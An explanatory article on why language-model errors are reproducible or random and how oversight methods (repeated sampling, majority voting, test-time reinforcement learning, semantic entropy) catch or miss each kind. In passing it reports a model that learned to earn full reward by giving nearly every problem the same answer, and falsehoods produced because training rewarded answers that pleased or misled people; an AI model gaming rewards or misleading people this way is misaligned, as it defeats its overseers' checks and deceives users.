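# Reproducible and Random Errors in Language Models, and How to Oversee Each

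## How a model's answers vary and what makes an error reproducible

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given a prompt, such as a question or an instruction, it writes an answer piece by piece. The same prompt can produce different answers because most systems include some randomness in how they write. Some mistakes therefore appear once and then disappear, while others come back however often one asks. Anyone who supervises such a system has to deal with both kinds, but the common check of asking several times and distrusting whatever varies catches only the mistakes that vary.

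### From a prompt to an answer

The pieces are tokens: words, parts of words or punctuation marks. At each step, as Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, explain, the model computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary, which usually holds tens or hundreds of thousands of them. A formula known as softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of each token is. The program draws a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and computes new scores for the next token. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If the model and its settings stay the same, a prompt therefore determines the probability of every answer the model could give. A sample is one answer drawn from that distribution.

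Hydari and Iqbal give the example of a customer-support program that has to pick its next action (they treat each action as one token, for simplicity). Looking up the order scores 2.5, escalating the case 1.35, asking for clarification 1.0 and denying the request −1.0. At a temperature of 1, the lookup has a 63.7% chance and the denial 1.9%. If denial is the mistake, the same model with the same scores makes it in about 0.1% of requests at a temperature of 0.5 and 7.9% at a temperature of 2.

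The formula would divide by zero at T = 0, so software treats a temperature of zero as an instruction to always choose the most likely token. Engineers call this greedy decoding.

The randomness comes from a pseudo-random number generator, a routine that follows fixed rules but produces output that looks random. For each token, it supplies a number between 0 and 1. In the example at temperature 1, any number below 0.637 selects the lookup, any number from 0.637 to 0.839 selects escalation, and so on for the remaining options. A seed is the generator's starting value. Rerunning a prompt with the same seed, the same model and exactly the same arithmetic produces the same answer. The seed determines which of the possible answers appears but doesn't change their probabilities, so getting the same mistake again with a fixed seed doesn't show how common the mistake is.

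### The per-prompt error rate

A model's per-prompt error rate is the total probability of its bad answers to one prompt, where bad means wrong or harmful. In the long run, this is the share of samples from that prompt that are bad. Nobody can list every possible answer, so a tester estimates the rate by drawing n samples, counting the k bad ones and computing k/n. With one sample, the estimate can only be 0 or 1, as *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) points out about safety tests that ask each question once.

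A reproducible error appears in all or nearly all samples from the same prompt, so its rate is close to 1. A stochastic error appears in only some samples, and its rate may be anywhere from one half to one in a million. The two are ends of one scale, with no sharp line between them.

In an invented example, a model answers each of three prompts ten times. The prompts ask for a historian's year of birth, the paper that introduced a certain method, and a safe dose of a medicine.

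| Prompt | What ten samples show | Error rates that fit the ten samples (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Year of birth | 10 wrong, all "1912" | 69% to 100% |
| Source paper | 3 wrong, naming three different papers that do not exist | 7% to 65% |
| Safe dose | 0 wrong | 0% to 31% |

Asking again doesn't expose the error in the year of birth, because every sample gives the same wrong answer. For the source paper, seven samples name the right one and the other three each name a different paper, so the most common answer is correct and the disagreement is a warning. The dose shows no errors in ten samples, but if its true error rate is one in a thousand, ten samples will miss the error 99% of the time (0.999 to the tenth power is 0.990). A tester would need about 3,000 samples for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. At that rate, a service that answers this question a million times will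 give about a thousand harmful doses.

The intervals in the last column are wide, which is easy to forget when ten out of ten samples agree.

The error rate also doesn't show whether a model repeats the same wrong answer. A model can be wrong ten times out of ten and give ten different wrong answers. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports a similar pattern on AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers, where the errors were often scattered across different numbers. A check that looks for disagreement between attempts might detect this kind of failure, so testers should record the wrong answers as well as count them.

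*HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026), a test of how well models operate particle-physics software, ran ten models on 28 tasks, five times each under identical settings. Of the 280 combinations of model and task, 231 gave the same result in all five runs, pass or fail, and 49 switched at least once. The average scores barely moved (their standard deviation between runs was 0.0126 on a scale from 0 to 1), so someone who looked only at the averages would have missed that about one in six combinations was unstable.

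Errors can also be reproducible when a model's answers are sampled at random. *Practice in Text, Act in Pixels* (2026) studied models that read text from images at a temperature of 0.7, so chance affected their answers. Two Qwen3-VL models repeatedly misread the same items, far more often than they would have if errors had occurred independently at the same rate. InternVL3, a model from another family, showed the same tendency, but the effect was much smaller and missed the threshold the researchers had set in advance.

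### Asking again and asking differently

Repeating a prompt exactly and rewording it are different tests of whether an error returns, and people confuse them. The per-prompt error rate covers only exact repeats, because any change of wording, even a comma, makes a new prompt with its own distribution of answers and its own error rate.

An error can repeat in every sample yet disappear when the question is reworded. For example, a model may incorrectly answer "1912" ten times out of ten to one phrasing and give the correct year ten times out of ten to another. An error can also vary from sample to sample yet persist across wordings, as when it appears in 30% of samples under every phrasing anyone tries. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) measures these two kinds of variation separately for each model and question, using the standard deviation of the answers over ten seeds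 with one fixed wording and the standard deviation over 30 wordings at temperature zero.

*Wrong and More Confident* (Akimitsu, 2026) shows that repeating a prompt can reveal little about the errors introduced by changing it. Thirty-eight models answered sixty graduate-level economics problems, five times each at temperature zero, with and without an irrelevant passage that was typically 37 words long. The passage cut accuracy by 12.3 percentage points but hardly changed the stability of the answers. On an index where 1 means the same answer all five times, stability fell from 0.878 to 0.869 when the prompt asked for an explanation and rose slightly when it did not.

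Akimitsu also found that models with no reasoning mode tended to repeat one wrong answer, while reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, varied their answers from run to run. One plausible cause is length, since more tokens mean more points where two runs can diverge.

### What temperature zero leaves open

Setting the temperature to zero (greedy decoding) fixes one of the many answers a model could give. That answer need not be typical, so removing chance this way doesn't necessarily show what the model "really" answers.

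Suppose an answer can open with any of three tokens, with probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%. The 40% opening always leads to a wrong answer, and both 30% openings lead to the right answer in different words. At temperature 1, the model is wrong in 40% of samples. At temperature zero, it always takes the 40% opening and is always wrong, so a random error looks reproducible. If the 40% opening led to the right answer and the other two led to wrong ones, the model would be wrong in 60% of samples at temperature 1 but never at temperature zero, so a test at temperature zero would miss the error.

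Setting the temperature to zero can also increase the variance between questions on a test. Suppose a model's chance of being right is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across a set of true-or-false questions, so that the variance of those chances is 1/12. Temperature zero moves each chance to 0 or 1, whichever is nearer, which triples the variance to 1/4. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites these two figures from Miller, who warns that a lower temperature may merely move variation from within each question to between questions, where sampling more answers to each question cannot average it away.

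And the freezing is itself unreliable. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has told programmers in its documentation that results at temperature 0.0 "will not be fully deterministic". The clearest measurement comes from September 2025, in Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. The lab gave the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open model, Qwen3-235B, a thousand times at temperature zero. It got 80 different texts, and the most common of them appeared only 78 times. All thousand were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 of them went on to place the physicist's birth in "Queens, New York" and eight in "New York City". (Neither version contradicts the other, so a difference between samples is not yet an error.)

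The answers vary because computers round numbers after each operation, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server usually processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, which users can't see, so to them the answers vary for no visible reason. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the relevant routines so that the order no longer depended on the batch size, and all thousand texts came out the same. In a separate timing test, the best version of the fix took 42 seconds, compared with 26 for the standard software.

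These tiny differences matter only where two tokens nearly tie. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) compared 32,640 token choices that a small model made once alone and once in a batch of 32. Batching changed 62 of them, all among the 4.3% of choices where the top two scores were within 0.05 of each other. Running the model alone twice changed nothing, and neither did batching when the computer stored its numbers in a more precise 32-bit format. Rare changes still add up over a long text. On a set of school mathematics problems, 53.8% of the answers differed in at least one token between the solo and batched runs before the researchers retrained the model to widen the gaps between scores. At temperature zero, an error should therefore recur if the wrong token has a clear lead, but it can appear or disappear with server traffic if the top two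 tokens nearly tie.

How much of this a user will notice depends a lot on the task. In *Beyond BLEU* (2026), which uses a language model to grade sign-language translations, repeated greedy calls returned identical text between 98% and 99.96% of the time, and less often as the outputs grew longer. Commercial services did worse in a test from October 2026. Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, sent 70 requests about medical-device documents to seven current models, each through two access routes, five times on each of two days. Twelve of the fourteen combinations changed a verdict, such as "Satisfied" or "Not satisfied", on at least one identical request. (Suzuki's employer sells a deterministic alternative, though the pattern fits the other measurements.)

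Most of these services no longer offer a true temperature zero. Eight of the fourteen rejected the setting, and the four from Google accepted it but, according to Google's documentation, ignore it. The one model that ran at temperature zero without reasoning, Claude Haiku 4.5, changed its verdict on 4 of 70 requests through one route and on none through the other. Suzuki cautions that five runs with the same verdict rule out only a chance of change above 45% per run.

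A model's answers can also change over time. One Google model in the same test gave steady verdicts within each day but changed one or two of them overnight, though its name stayed the same. A provider can alter a model or its servers without saying so, and outsiders can't easily distinguish such a change from chance. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) reports a case of this difficulty. Claude Opus 5 had rejected 23, 26 and 29 of 30 flawed problems in three runs. On a retest, its score dropped by more than the earlier runs had varied, and the researchers could not tell whether the model had changed or three runs had been too few to show its normal range.

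### Checking the answers

Oversight means that people, or programs working for them, check what a model produces and step in when it goes wrong. In red-teaming, one form of oversight, testers deliberately search for inputs that make a model fail, before or after release. They have to divide their effort between trying more prompts and drawing more samples from each. They can find the year-of-birth error with a single sample if they ask that question and know the answer. To find the dose error, they would have to draw thousands of samples from a prompt even though the first ten showed no sign of trouble.

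A consistency check is any test that treats agreement between several answers as evidence that they are right. It would flag the source papers, which differ from answer to answer, but accept "1912".

Researchers usually grade such detectors by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspect than a randomly chosen right one, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. Suppose a detector uses disagreement between samples as its score. Two right answers score 0.1 and 0.2, a stochastic error scores 0.6, and a reproducible error scores 0. The stochastic error scores higher than both right answers and the reproducible error scores lower than both, so the detector ranks two of the four pairs correctly and its AUROC is 0.5, the same as guessing. A single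 AUROC over a mixed set of errors can therefore hide that a detector catches one kind of error and misses the other.

Self-consistency is a method of drawing several reasoned answers to a prompt and keeping the most common one. Despite the similar name, a self-consistent error is a wrong answer that the model repeats, in meaning if not in wording, in every one of a fixed number of samples. When applied to the question about the historian's year of birth, self-consistency returns 1912.

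## Majority voting over repeated answers

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced self-consistency in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. The method relies on the assumption that wrong answers will split the vote, since a problem usually has many wrong answers and only one right one.

### How self-consistency works

The user first shows the model a few worked examples, so that it writes out its reasoning before it answers (a "chain of thought"). The user then draws m samples with some randomness, so that the reasoning differs from one to the next. Wang and colleagues used temperatures of 0.5 and 0.7. A small program picks out the final answer from each sample, for instance the first number after "The answer is", ignores the reasoning and counts. The method returns

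â = argmaxₐ Σᵢ 1(aᵢ = a)

where aᵢ is the answer in sample i, and 1(aᵢ = a) is 1 if that answer equals a and 0 otherwise. The winner needs more votes than any other answer but may have well under half of them, so "majority" is a loose word for it.

In 2022, Google's PaLM-540B solved 56.5% of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with a single greedy answer and 74.4% with a majority vote over 40 samples. A much weaker model, UL2-20B, improved only from 4.1% to 7.3%. Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the probability the model assigned to that line of reasoning (adjusted for length), and got 74.1%, no better than a plain count. The model had assigned nearly the same probability to its right and wrong solutions.

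To count votes, the program has to check whether two answers are the same. This is easy for numbers and multiple-choice letters but hard for essays.

### The mathematics of the vote

Take a question with two possible answers, where each sample has a chance p of being right. With an odd number of votes n, the chance that the vote is right is

P = Σₖ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summing over k from (n + 1)/2 to n

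where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples out of n.

| Chance that one sample is right | 5 votes | 25 votes | 101 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 68% | 85% | 98% |
| 40% | 32% | 15% | 2% |

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, gives this formula with the condition that p is above one half, in which case the chance of a correct majority approaches 1 as votes are added. Below one half, it approaches 0. The formula also assumes that the samples are independent, which is sound for repeated draws from one prompt. But the samples all come from the same distribution, so if that distribution favors a wrong answer, adding votes makes that answer more likely to win.

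With more than two possible answers, the right one can win with less than half the votes. If 40% of samples are right and three wrong answers get 20% each, a large enough vote picks the right answer. But if 40% are right and a single wrong answer gets 50%, it picks the wrong one. A user therefore can't predict from the model's accuracy on single samples whether voting will help.

*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes two ways a vote can go wrong. The model's most likely answer may be wrong, or the most common answer in the sample may, by chance, differ from the model's most likely one. More votes correct only the second kind of error, and it can take many of them. If the two leading answers have probabilities p₁ and p₂, with a gap d = p₁ − p₂, the more likely answer leads 95% of the time after roughly 2.7 (p₁ + p₂ − d²)/d²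 votes. That is about 65 votes for a 60–40 split and about 6,800 for a 51–49 split.

Voting also changes what kind of error a user sees. Random errors that occur in a minority of samples become rarer, while those that occur in a majority become reproducible. On a two-answer question, a majority vote over 25 samples is wrong 15% of the time if the model errs on 40% of samples, and 85% of the time if the model errs on 60%.

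Like majority voting, temperature zero pushes error rates towards 0 or 1, but the two methods can give different answers. In the earlier example of three openings, greedy decoding was always wrong, but a vote would usually return the right answer because two of the openings, with a probability of 30% each, lead to it.

### Voting with newer models

Newer models make fewer mistakes on the old tests, which leaves voting less to correct. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) found that the gains level off after a few samples and, in some configurations, turn into losses at high sample counts. Losses are more common on harder questions. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) compared the expected accuracy of a 64-sample vote with that of one sample on each problem in GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level, four-option science questions. The vote did worse on 56.6% of the problems for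 one small model and 65.7% for another. Neither the level of agreement nor the model's uncertainty about its tokens, measured on a few samples, could show in advance which problems to exclude from voting.

Many newer models are reasoning models, and the reasoning appears to make their mistakes more alike. The best evidence comes from Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, who used two Qwen3 models whose reasoning mode can be switched on or off without changing the model itself. Althoubi measured the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem coincide:

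C = Σₐ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

Here n is the number of wrong samples and nₐ is the number that give the wrong answer a. If three of five wrong samples give 12 and two give 15, C is (6 + 2)/20, or 0.4. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, C for the smaller model was 0.379 with reasoning off and 0.509 with it on. C rose with reasoning on in all ten combinations of model size and test. Nine of these had enough problems where both modes made at least two errors to compare the modes on those problems alone. C rose in all nine, so the increase doesn't come from reasoning models failing on different, harder problems.

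This seems to conflict with Akimitsu's finding that the models that repeated a single wrong answer were those without a reasoning mode. But Akimitsu compared different models at temperature zero, where short answers can vary little, whereas Althoubi compared each model with itself at temperature 0.6.

Majority voting over eight answers eliminated about a quarter of the correctable errors on MATH-500, both for reasoning models and for the others. Accuracy rose by only 1.1 percentage points for reasoning models, compared with 3.5 for the others, because the reasoning models were already close to the ceiling. Reasoning made the errors more alike, which makes voting less effective, but it also cut the share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right from 36.9% to 13.6%, and the two effects roughly canceled.

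Across 280 combinations of method, model and test, Althoubi found none in which giving more weight to confident answers beat a plain count, after correcting for the number of comparisons. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) recommends that anyone who proposes a more sophisticated rule report how often it replaces a wrong majority answer with a right one, and how often it does the reverse. Net accuracy alone doesn't show how many right answers the rule overturned.

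### Training a model on its own majority

The voting methods described so far don't change the model. Researchers had also trained models on answers chosen by vote, usually for one or a few rounds, and in 2025 they began using the vote as a continuing source of rewards in reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning scores a model's answers and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. In mathematics, the score usually comes from a known solution. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaced the known solution with a vote, so nobody has to supply a correct answer. Its method, test-time reinforcement learning, draws 64 answers to a question and treats the most common one as correct. Answers that match it earn a reward of 1, and the rest earn 0. The method trains the model on 32 of the 64 answers, then repeats the cycle with the updated model.

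Training on its own majority-vote answers raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 12.9% to 40.2% on the 2024 AIME competition and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, but lowered it from 29.1% to 27.7% on GPQA-Diamond. The model was tested on the same questions it had trained on, but training on one test also raised its scores on others. On the AMC, another mathematics competition, a smaller model scored more than 20 points above its own original majority vote, so it had done more than memorize those answers.

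A model can learn from wrong labels partly because a wrong label still gives most wrong answers the correct reward, which is zero. Suppose ten samples contain the right answer once, one wrong answer twice, and seven other wrong answers once each. The vote picks the repeated wrong answer. Two samples earn a reward they should not have, one misses a reward it should have had, and the other seven correctly earn nothing, so 70% of the rewards are right even though the label is wrong. On AIME, Zuo and colleagues found that the vote was right on only 37% of questions at the start, but 92% of the rewards were right. The model's errors were so scattered that its most common answer made up just 16.6% of all answers.

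That 92% makes the results look better than they are, because the remaining mistakes are the ones that matter. *TRUER* (2026) examined the rewards during such training on MATH-500 and found that 94.21% were correct at the end. Of the incorrect rewards, 82% went to wrong answers.

The rest of the explanation is that training combines many questions. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, calculated that less than 1% of the change in a model's answer to a question comes from training on that question, and the remainder comes from the other questions in the batch. If the wrong labels on different questions push the model in unrelated directions, they cancel out, while the correct labels add up. On five models, the update from majority labels pointed in the same direction as the update from true labels, within measurement error.

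To find out when majority training fails, Wilson and colleagues deliberately corrupted true labels. Flipping 20% of the scores at random preserved the direction of the update. Flipping the same share by one rule for all questions (marking the longest correct answers wrong and the shortest wrong answers correct) reduced the update's cosine with the true direction to 0.29, where 1 means the same direction and 0 an unrelated one. Majority training should therefore fail when many questions share an error, as with a popular misconception, but they did not test this prediction on real misconceptions.

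Of 134 hard problems that the model never trained on, 66 had a wrong majority answer at first. After 20 steps of training, 13 of those 66 had a right one, about three times as many as redrawing the samples would produce by chance.

### From scattered errors to one fixed error

On a question that the model does train on, the pull is towards whatever answer led at the start. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, proved this for the case where the majority answer stays the same from round to round and each round makes it more likely. If p is the probability of the majority answer, the best the model can do in one round is to move it to

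p′ = p·c / (p·c + 1 − p), with c = exp(1/β)

where β sets how strongly the training resists change. In other words, a full round multiplies the odds of the majority answer by c. (A real training step covers only part of that distance.)

In the earlier question, the right answer had 40% and one wrong answer had 50%. If a third answer has the remaining 10% and c = 2, five full rounds raise the wrong answer to 97% and lower the right one to 2.4%. Two samples would disagree 58% of the time before training but only about 6% of the time afterwards, so a consistency check that would have flagged this question before training now passes it.

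The scoring in GRPO, a common training algorithm, speeds up the loss of variety. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. If a share v of the samples agree, each dissenting sample scores −√(v/(1 − v)), which is −1 when half agree, −3 at 90% and about −10 at 99%. *JURY-RL* (2026) identifies these growing penalties as one reason variety collapses under majority rewards.

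Chance can determine which answer wins. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, trained small models on ten-option questions and counted a question as decided once an answer reached 95%. When two answers start close together, the winner depends largely on the chance results of the first few votes and on side effects from updates to the other answers. In one simulated example, the answer that started second won 30% of the time. The researchers continued training on 1,792 decided questions, and the winning answer never changed on any of them. A second training run with different random draws might therefore have left the same model with a different permanent error, or with none.

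Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, followed individual problems through training. When they trained Llama-3.2-3B on MATH-500, its average accuracy rose from 43.9% to 52.1%, but it got worse on 53.8% of the problems, and only 0.2% went from unsolved to solved. The average rose because the model became more reliable on problems it could already do. Among the problems where it got worse or that it had never solved, the correct answer won about 58% of the votes early on and almost none in the last third of training. The stronger Qwen3-4B got worse on only 0.8% of problems and newly solved 0.4%. This makes the result easier to reconcile with the repairs that Wilson and colleagues saw, since they also trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

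If training on a large set of problems continues long enough, the damage spreads to all of them. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DAPO, a set of about 17,000 mathematics problems. For the first few hundred steps, its accuracy on other tests rose about as fast as with true labels. Accuracy peaked between 400 and 600 steps, at about three quarters of what true labels eventually achieved, then fell as agreement between samples rose sharply. The model had learned to earn the full reward by giving almost every problem the same final answer.

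He et al. tuned the settings of a smaller model as well as they could, but training still collapsed at around 1,000 steps. Whether it collapsed depended on the number of problems. In runs of 600 steps, training stayed stable on 32 or 128 problems but collapsed on 512 or more. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, which may partly explain why the early reports were so good.

In one experiment, He and colleagues picked 32 problems on which the model's majority answer was almost always wrong. After 100 training steps, the majority answer was wrong on all 32, and the samples increasingly agreed. The model's scores on two other mathematics tests still rose. A developer who looked only at those scores would have concluded that the training had worked, which was true except on the 32 problems.

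Several remedies help, but most need some information from outside the vote. Shafayat and colleagues kept true answers for 1% of the problems and checked accuracy on them, which let them stop training near the peak. They also prevented the collapse, with little loss of accuracy, by taking the labels from the original model and never updating them, though Wilson and colleagues found that such labels deliver much less of the useful update. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses external tools to check answers before counting them. Lin and colleagues use no outside information. They track how often the majority answer changes between steps and weaken the training on problems where it is unstable or has settled after a contest between answers. This cut the share of problems on which Llama got worse from 60.2% to 28.0%.

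### Whether other training narrows answers too

Training on true labels also makes a model's answers more alike, though apparently less than training on majority labels does. In Wilson et al.'s experiments, true labels raised accuracy on MATH-500 by 26 points for a single sample but by only 10 for a vote over 64. With majority labels, the gains were 24 and 3 points. In both cases the gap between the single answer and the vote narrowed, as one would expect if training moves the model towards the answer a vote would have chosen anyway. He et al. likewise found that the randomness of the model's token choices fell faster under majority rewards than under true ones.

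It is less clear whether this makes *wrong* answers more alike. Althoubi cites work by Saha and colleagues in which reinforcement learning with true labels sharply reduced how varied a model's continuations of a solution were. Saha and colleagues had removed all incorrect solutions beforehand, so their result covers only the variety among correct ones. Althoubi's own experiment measures wrong answers, but it switches reasoning on and off in an already trained model. A direct test would compare one model's wrong answers before and after ordinary post-training.

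Some narrowing of a model's answers is a normal part of learning. A model that gets a problem right every time has no variety left in its answers to that problem, and in the failed runs that Zuo and colleagues describe, randomness stayed high throughout. Variety also doesn't guarantee that a model is learning well. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) found in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* that Llama models kept more varied outputs than Qwen models during reinforcement learning but improved less on new problems.

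It also matters whether variety is measured in the wording or in the final answers. After its collapse, Shafayat and colleagues' model wrote a string of nearly random tokens before each identical final answer, so it would have seemed unusually varied if judged by its wording.

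## Semantic entropy as a detector of made-up answers

Majority voting discards the disagreement between samples, but that disagreement can be a warning, because a model that makes up an answer will often make up a different one when asked again. Researchers have used this to build detectors that also work on sentences and paragraphs, where majority voting is hard to apply.

### Comparing a passage with other samples

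*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) tested an early detector of this kind on text by OpenAI's GPT-3. To check a passage, the detector draws 20 more samples from the same prompt, then scores each sentence of the passage by how poorly the samples support it. In the most accurate of five variants, a language model reads each sample and answers whether it supports the sentence. A yes counts as 0, a no as 1 and anything else as 0.5, and the sentence's score is the average over the samples.

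GPT-3 wrote 238 passages in the style of Wikipedia, mostly about people, and the researchers graded all 1,908 sentences by hand. They scored each detector by the area under its precision-recall curve, which rises towards 100 as the detector finds more of the wrong sentences with fewer false alarms. Guessing would have scored 73.0, because about 73% of the sentences contained an error. The best variant scored 93.4, and one that needed less computation, using a small model trained to recognize contradictions, scored 92.5. Detectors based on GPT-3's own token probabilities scored at most 87.5.

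A harder test was to find the wholly invented sentences in passages that were not entirely invented. Guessing scored 29.7 and the best variant scored 53.2. The same checker scored 65.3 when it compared the sentences with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article, so one trustworthy source helped more than 20 further samples.

The best variant also takes a lot of compute, since it needs 20 calls to a language model for every sentence. With four samples, its correlation with human grades of whole passages fell only from 0.783 to 0.765.

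### How semantic entropy works

People use "hallucination" for almost any false statement by a language model. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (*Nature*, 2024), Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues studied a narrower category they named confabulation, a claim that is both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that an irrelevant detail such as the random seed can change it. Confabulations are therefore random errors. For example, when asked for the target of the drug sotorasib, a model sometimes correctly answers KRAS G12C and sometimes incorrectly answers KRAS G12D.

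Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. It is 0 when one outcome is certain and highest when all outcomes are equally likely. Semantic entropy groups answers by meaning before computing entropy, because entropy over the exact wording would misleadingly count "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris" as three different answers.

The program draws M answers to a question at temperature 1 (M was ten in most of the paper). Two answers belong in the same group if each entails the other, meaning that if either is true, the other must be too. A language model judges entailment and is also given the question, because "Paris" on its own is not a claim about France. The program compares each answer in turn with the first member of every existing group. If none matches, the answer starts a new group.

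The probability of a group C, given the prompt x, is the sum of the probabilities of the answers s in it:

P(C | x) = Σₛ P(s | x), summing over the answers s in C

Because every extra token lowers an answer's probability, Farquhar and colleagues use the average log-probability per token in place of the total. They then divide each group's sum by the total for all groups, so that the results add up to 1, and compute

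SE(x) = −Σᵢ P(Cᵢ | x) ln P(Cᵢ | x)

Some services don't reveal token probabilities. For these, a "discrete" version only counts the nᵢ answers in each group:

SE(x) ≈ −Σᵢ (nᵢ/M) ln(nᵢ/M)

The two versions can differ on a small sample. Suppose a model gives the answers "1912", "In 1912" and "1915", with length-adjusted probabilities of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2. The first two answers mean the same thing, so they form one group with a total of 0.6, and "1915" forms another with 0.2. Dividing each total by their sum of 0.8 gives 0.75 and 0.25, and an entropy of 0.56 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). Counting the answers in each group instead gives shares of two thirds and one third, and an entropy of 0.64 nats.

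For ten answers in groups of 5, 3 and 2, the counting formula gives −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2), or about 1.03 nats. The table compares this split with others, including those from the earlier source-paper and year-of-birth examples.

| Ten answers | Entropy in nats |
|---|---|
| Groups of 5, 3 and 2 | 1.03 |
| Source paper: 7 right, 3 naming different papers that do not exist | 0.94 |
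| Ten different answers | 2.30 |
| Ten answers with one meaning, right | 0 |
| Year of birth: ten answers with one meaning, wrong | 0 |

All answers to a question share one score, so someone who receives one of the seven correct source papers gets the same warning as someone who receives an invented one.

### Results on short answers and biographies

Farquhar and colleagues tested six open models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The questions came from five datasets covering trivia (TriviaQA), general knowledge (SQuAD), the life sciences (BioASQ), real Google queries (NQ-Open) and arithmetic word problems (SVAMP). They used 400 test questions from each dataset and withheld any accompanying passage that contained the answer, because the models made too few mistakes to study when they had the passages. To decide whether a model was right, they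 sampled one more answer to each question at a temperature of 0.1 and had GPT-4 compare it with the reference answer.

| Method | What it uses | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Spread of ten answers over meanings | 0.790 |
| P(True) | The model's own judgment of its answer, after seeing other samples and some graded examples | 0.698 |
| Naive entropy | Spread of ten answers over wordings | 0.691 |
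| Embedding regression | A classifier trained on the model's internal numbers and graded answers | 0.687 |

These figures are averages over all 30 combinations of model and question set. Semantic entropy stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes, and the counting version performed about as well. Embedding regression did worse when its training questions came from a different set than the test questions. Semantic entropy avoids this problem because it needs no training.

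At an AUROC of 0.79, the detector still ranks about one in five pairs of a right and a wrong answer in the wrong order. The test counted every wrong answer, including those that a model repeats each time, so Farquhar and colleagues regard the figure as a lower bound on how well the method detects confabulations. They also infer that confabulations were a main category of error, because embedding regression, which can learn to recognize other kinds, did worse. That inference is indirect, because embedding regression would also have done worse if it were simply a weak classifier.

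The models are also old. If reasoning makes a model's wrong answers more alike, as Althoubi found, newer models leave less disagreement to detect. Results also depend on the benchmark. On the one in *BEACON* (2026), semantic entropy alone reached only 0.595 and variants of SelfCheckGPT reached 0.579, while a detector that combined semantic entropy with 30 other features reached 0.825.

Paragraphs need more preparation, because two samples of a biography may differ simply because one describes the person's family and the other the person's career. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write about 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but little other coverage online. A language model split the biographies into 150 factual claims, of which 45 turned out to be wrong. For each claim, the procedure

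1. has a language model write six questions that the claim might answer,
2. asks GPT-4 each question three times,
3. computes the discrete entropy of the three new answers together with the original claim, and
4. averages the six entropies.

That makes 18 new answers for every claim. The method had a higher AUROC than a version of P(True) or asking GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true. But if a user discarded more than the most suspect 20% of claims, the remaining claims were slightly more accurate with P(True). Most of the method's errors came from the first step, where the generated questions sometimes missed the point of the claim.

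GPT-4 often declined to answer. Ten refusals would form a single group with an entropy of 0, the same score as ten correct answers, so Farquhar and colleagues treated the entropy as maximal if more than half the answers to a question contained words such as "unknown" or "not available". *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) points out that this overlap gets worse as developers train models to admit ignorance, because honest refusals and confidently stated facts both have low entropy.

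### Errors outside the definition

Farquhar and colleagues exclude several kinds of wrong answer from confabulation. A model may be consistently wrong because its training data contained a common misconception. It may produce a falsehood because its training rewarded answers that pleased or misled people. Or it may fail systematically at reasoning or at applying what it learned to new situations. They think these failures only resemble confabulation and need separate remedies. They also state that their method doesn't guarantee that an answer is factual.

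The definition refers to causes, but the detector measures only how much the answers vary, which doesn't always reveal the cause. A model that knows nothing about a historian may still guess 1912 every time, which gives an entropy of 0. A falsehood produced for reward may differ in its details from sample to sample, which would raise the entropy even though the definition excludes such falsehoods. A low score therefore doesn't show which of the excluded failures might be present. OATML, the Oxford research group behind the paper, says in a blog post of the same title that users can be "moderately confident" of having ruled out a careless error, and warns against relying on the method for more than that.

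*Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that such repeated errors are common in some datasets, where the answer was wrong for nearly half of the questions on which all samples agreed.

### False alarms

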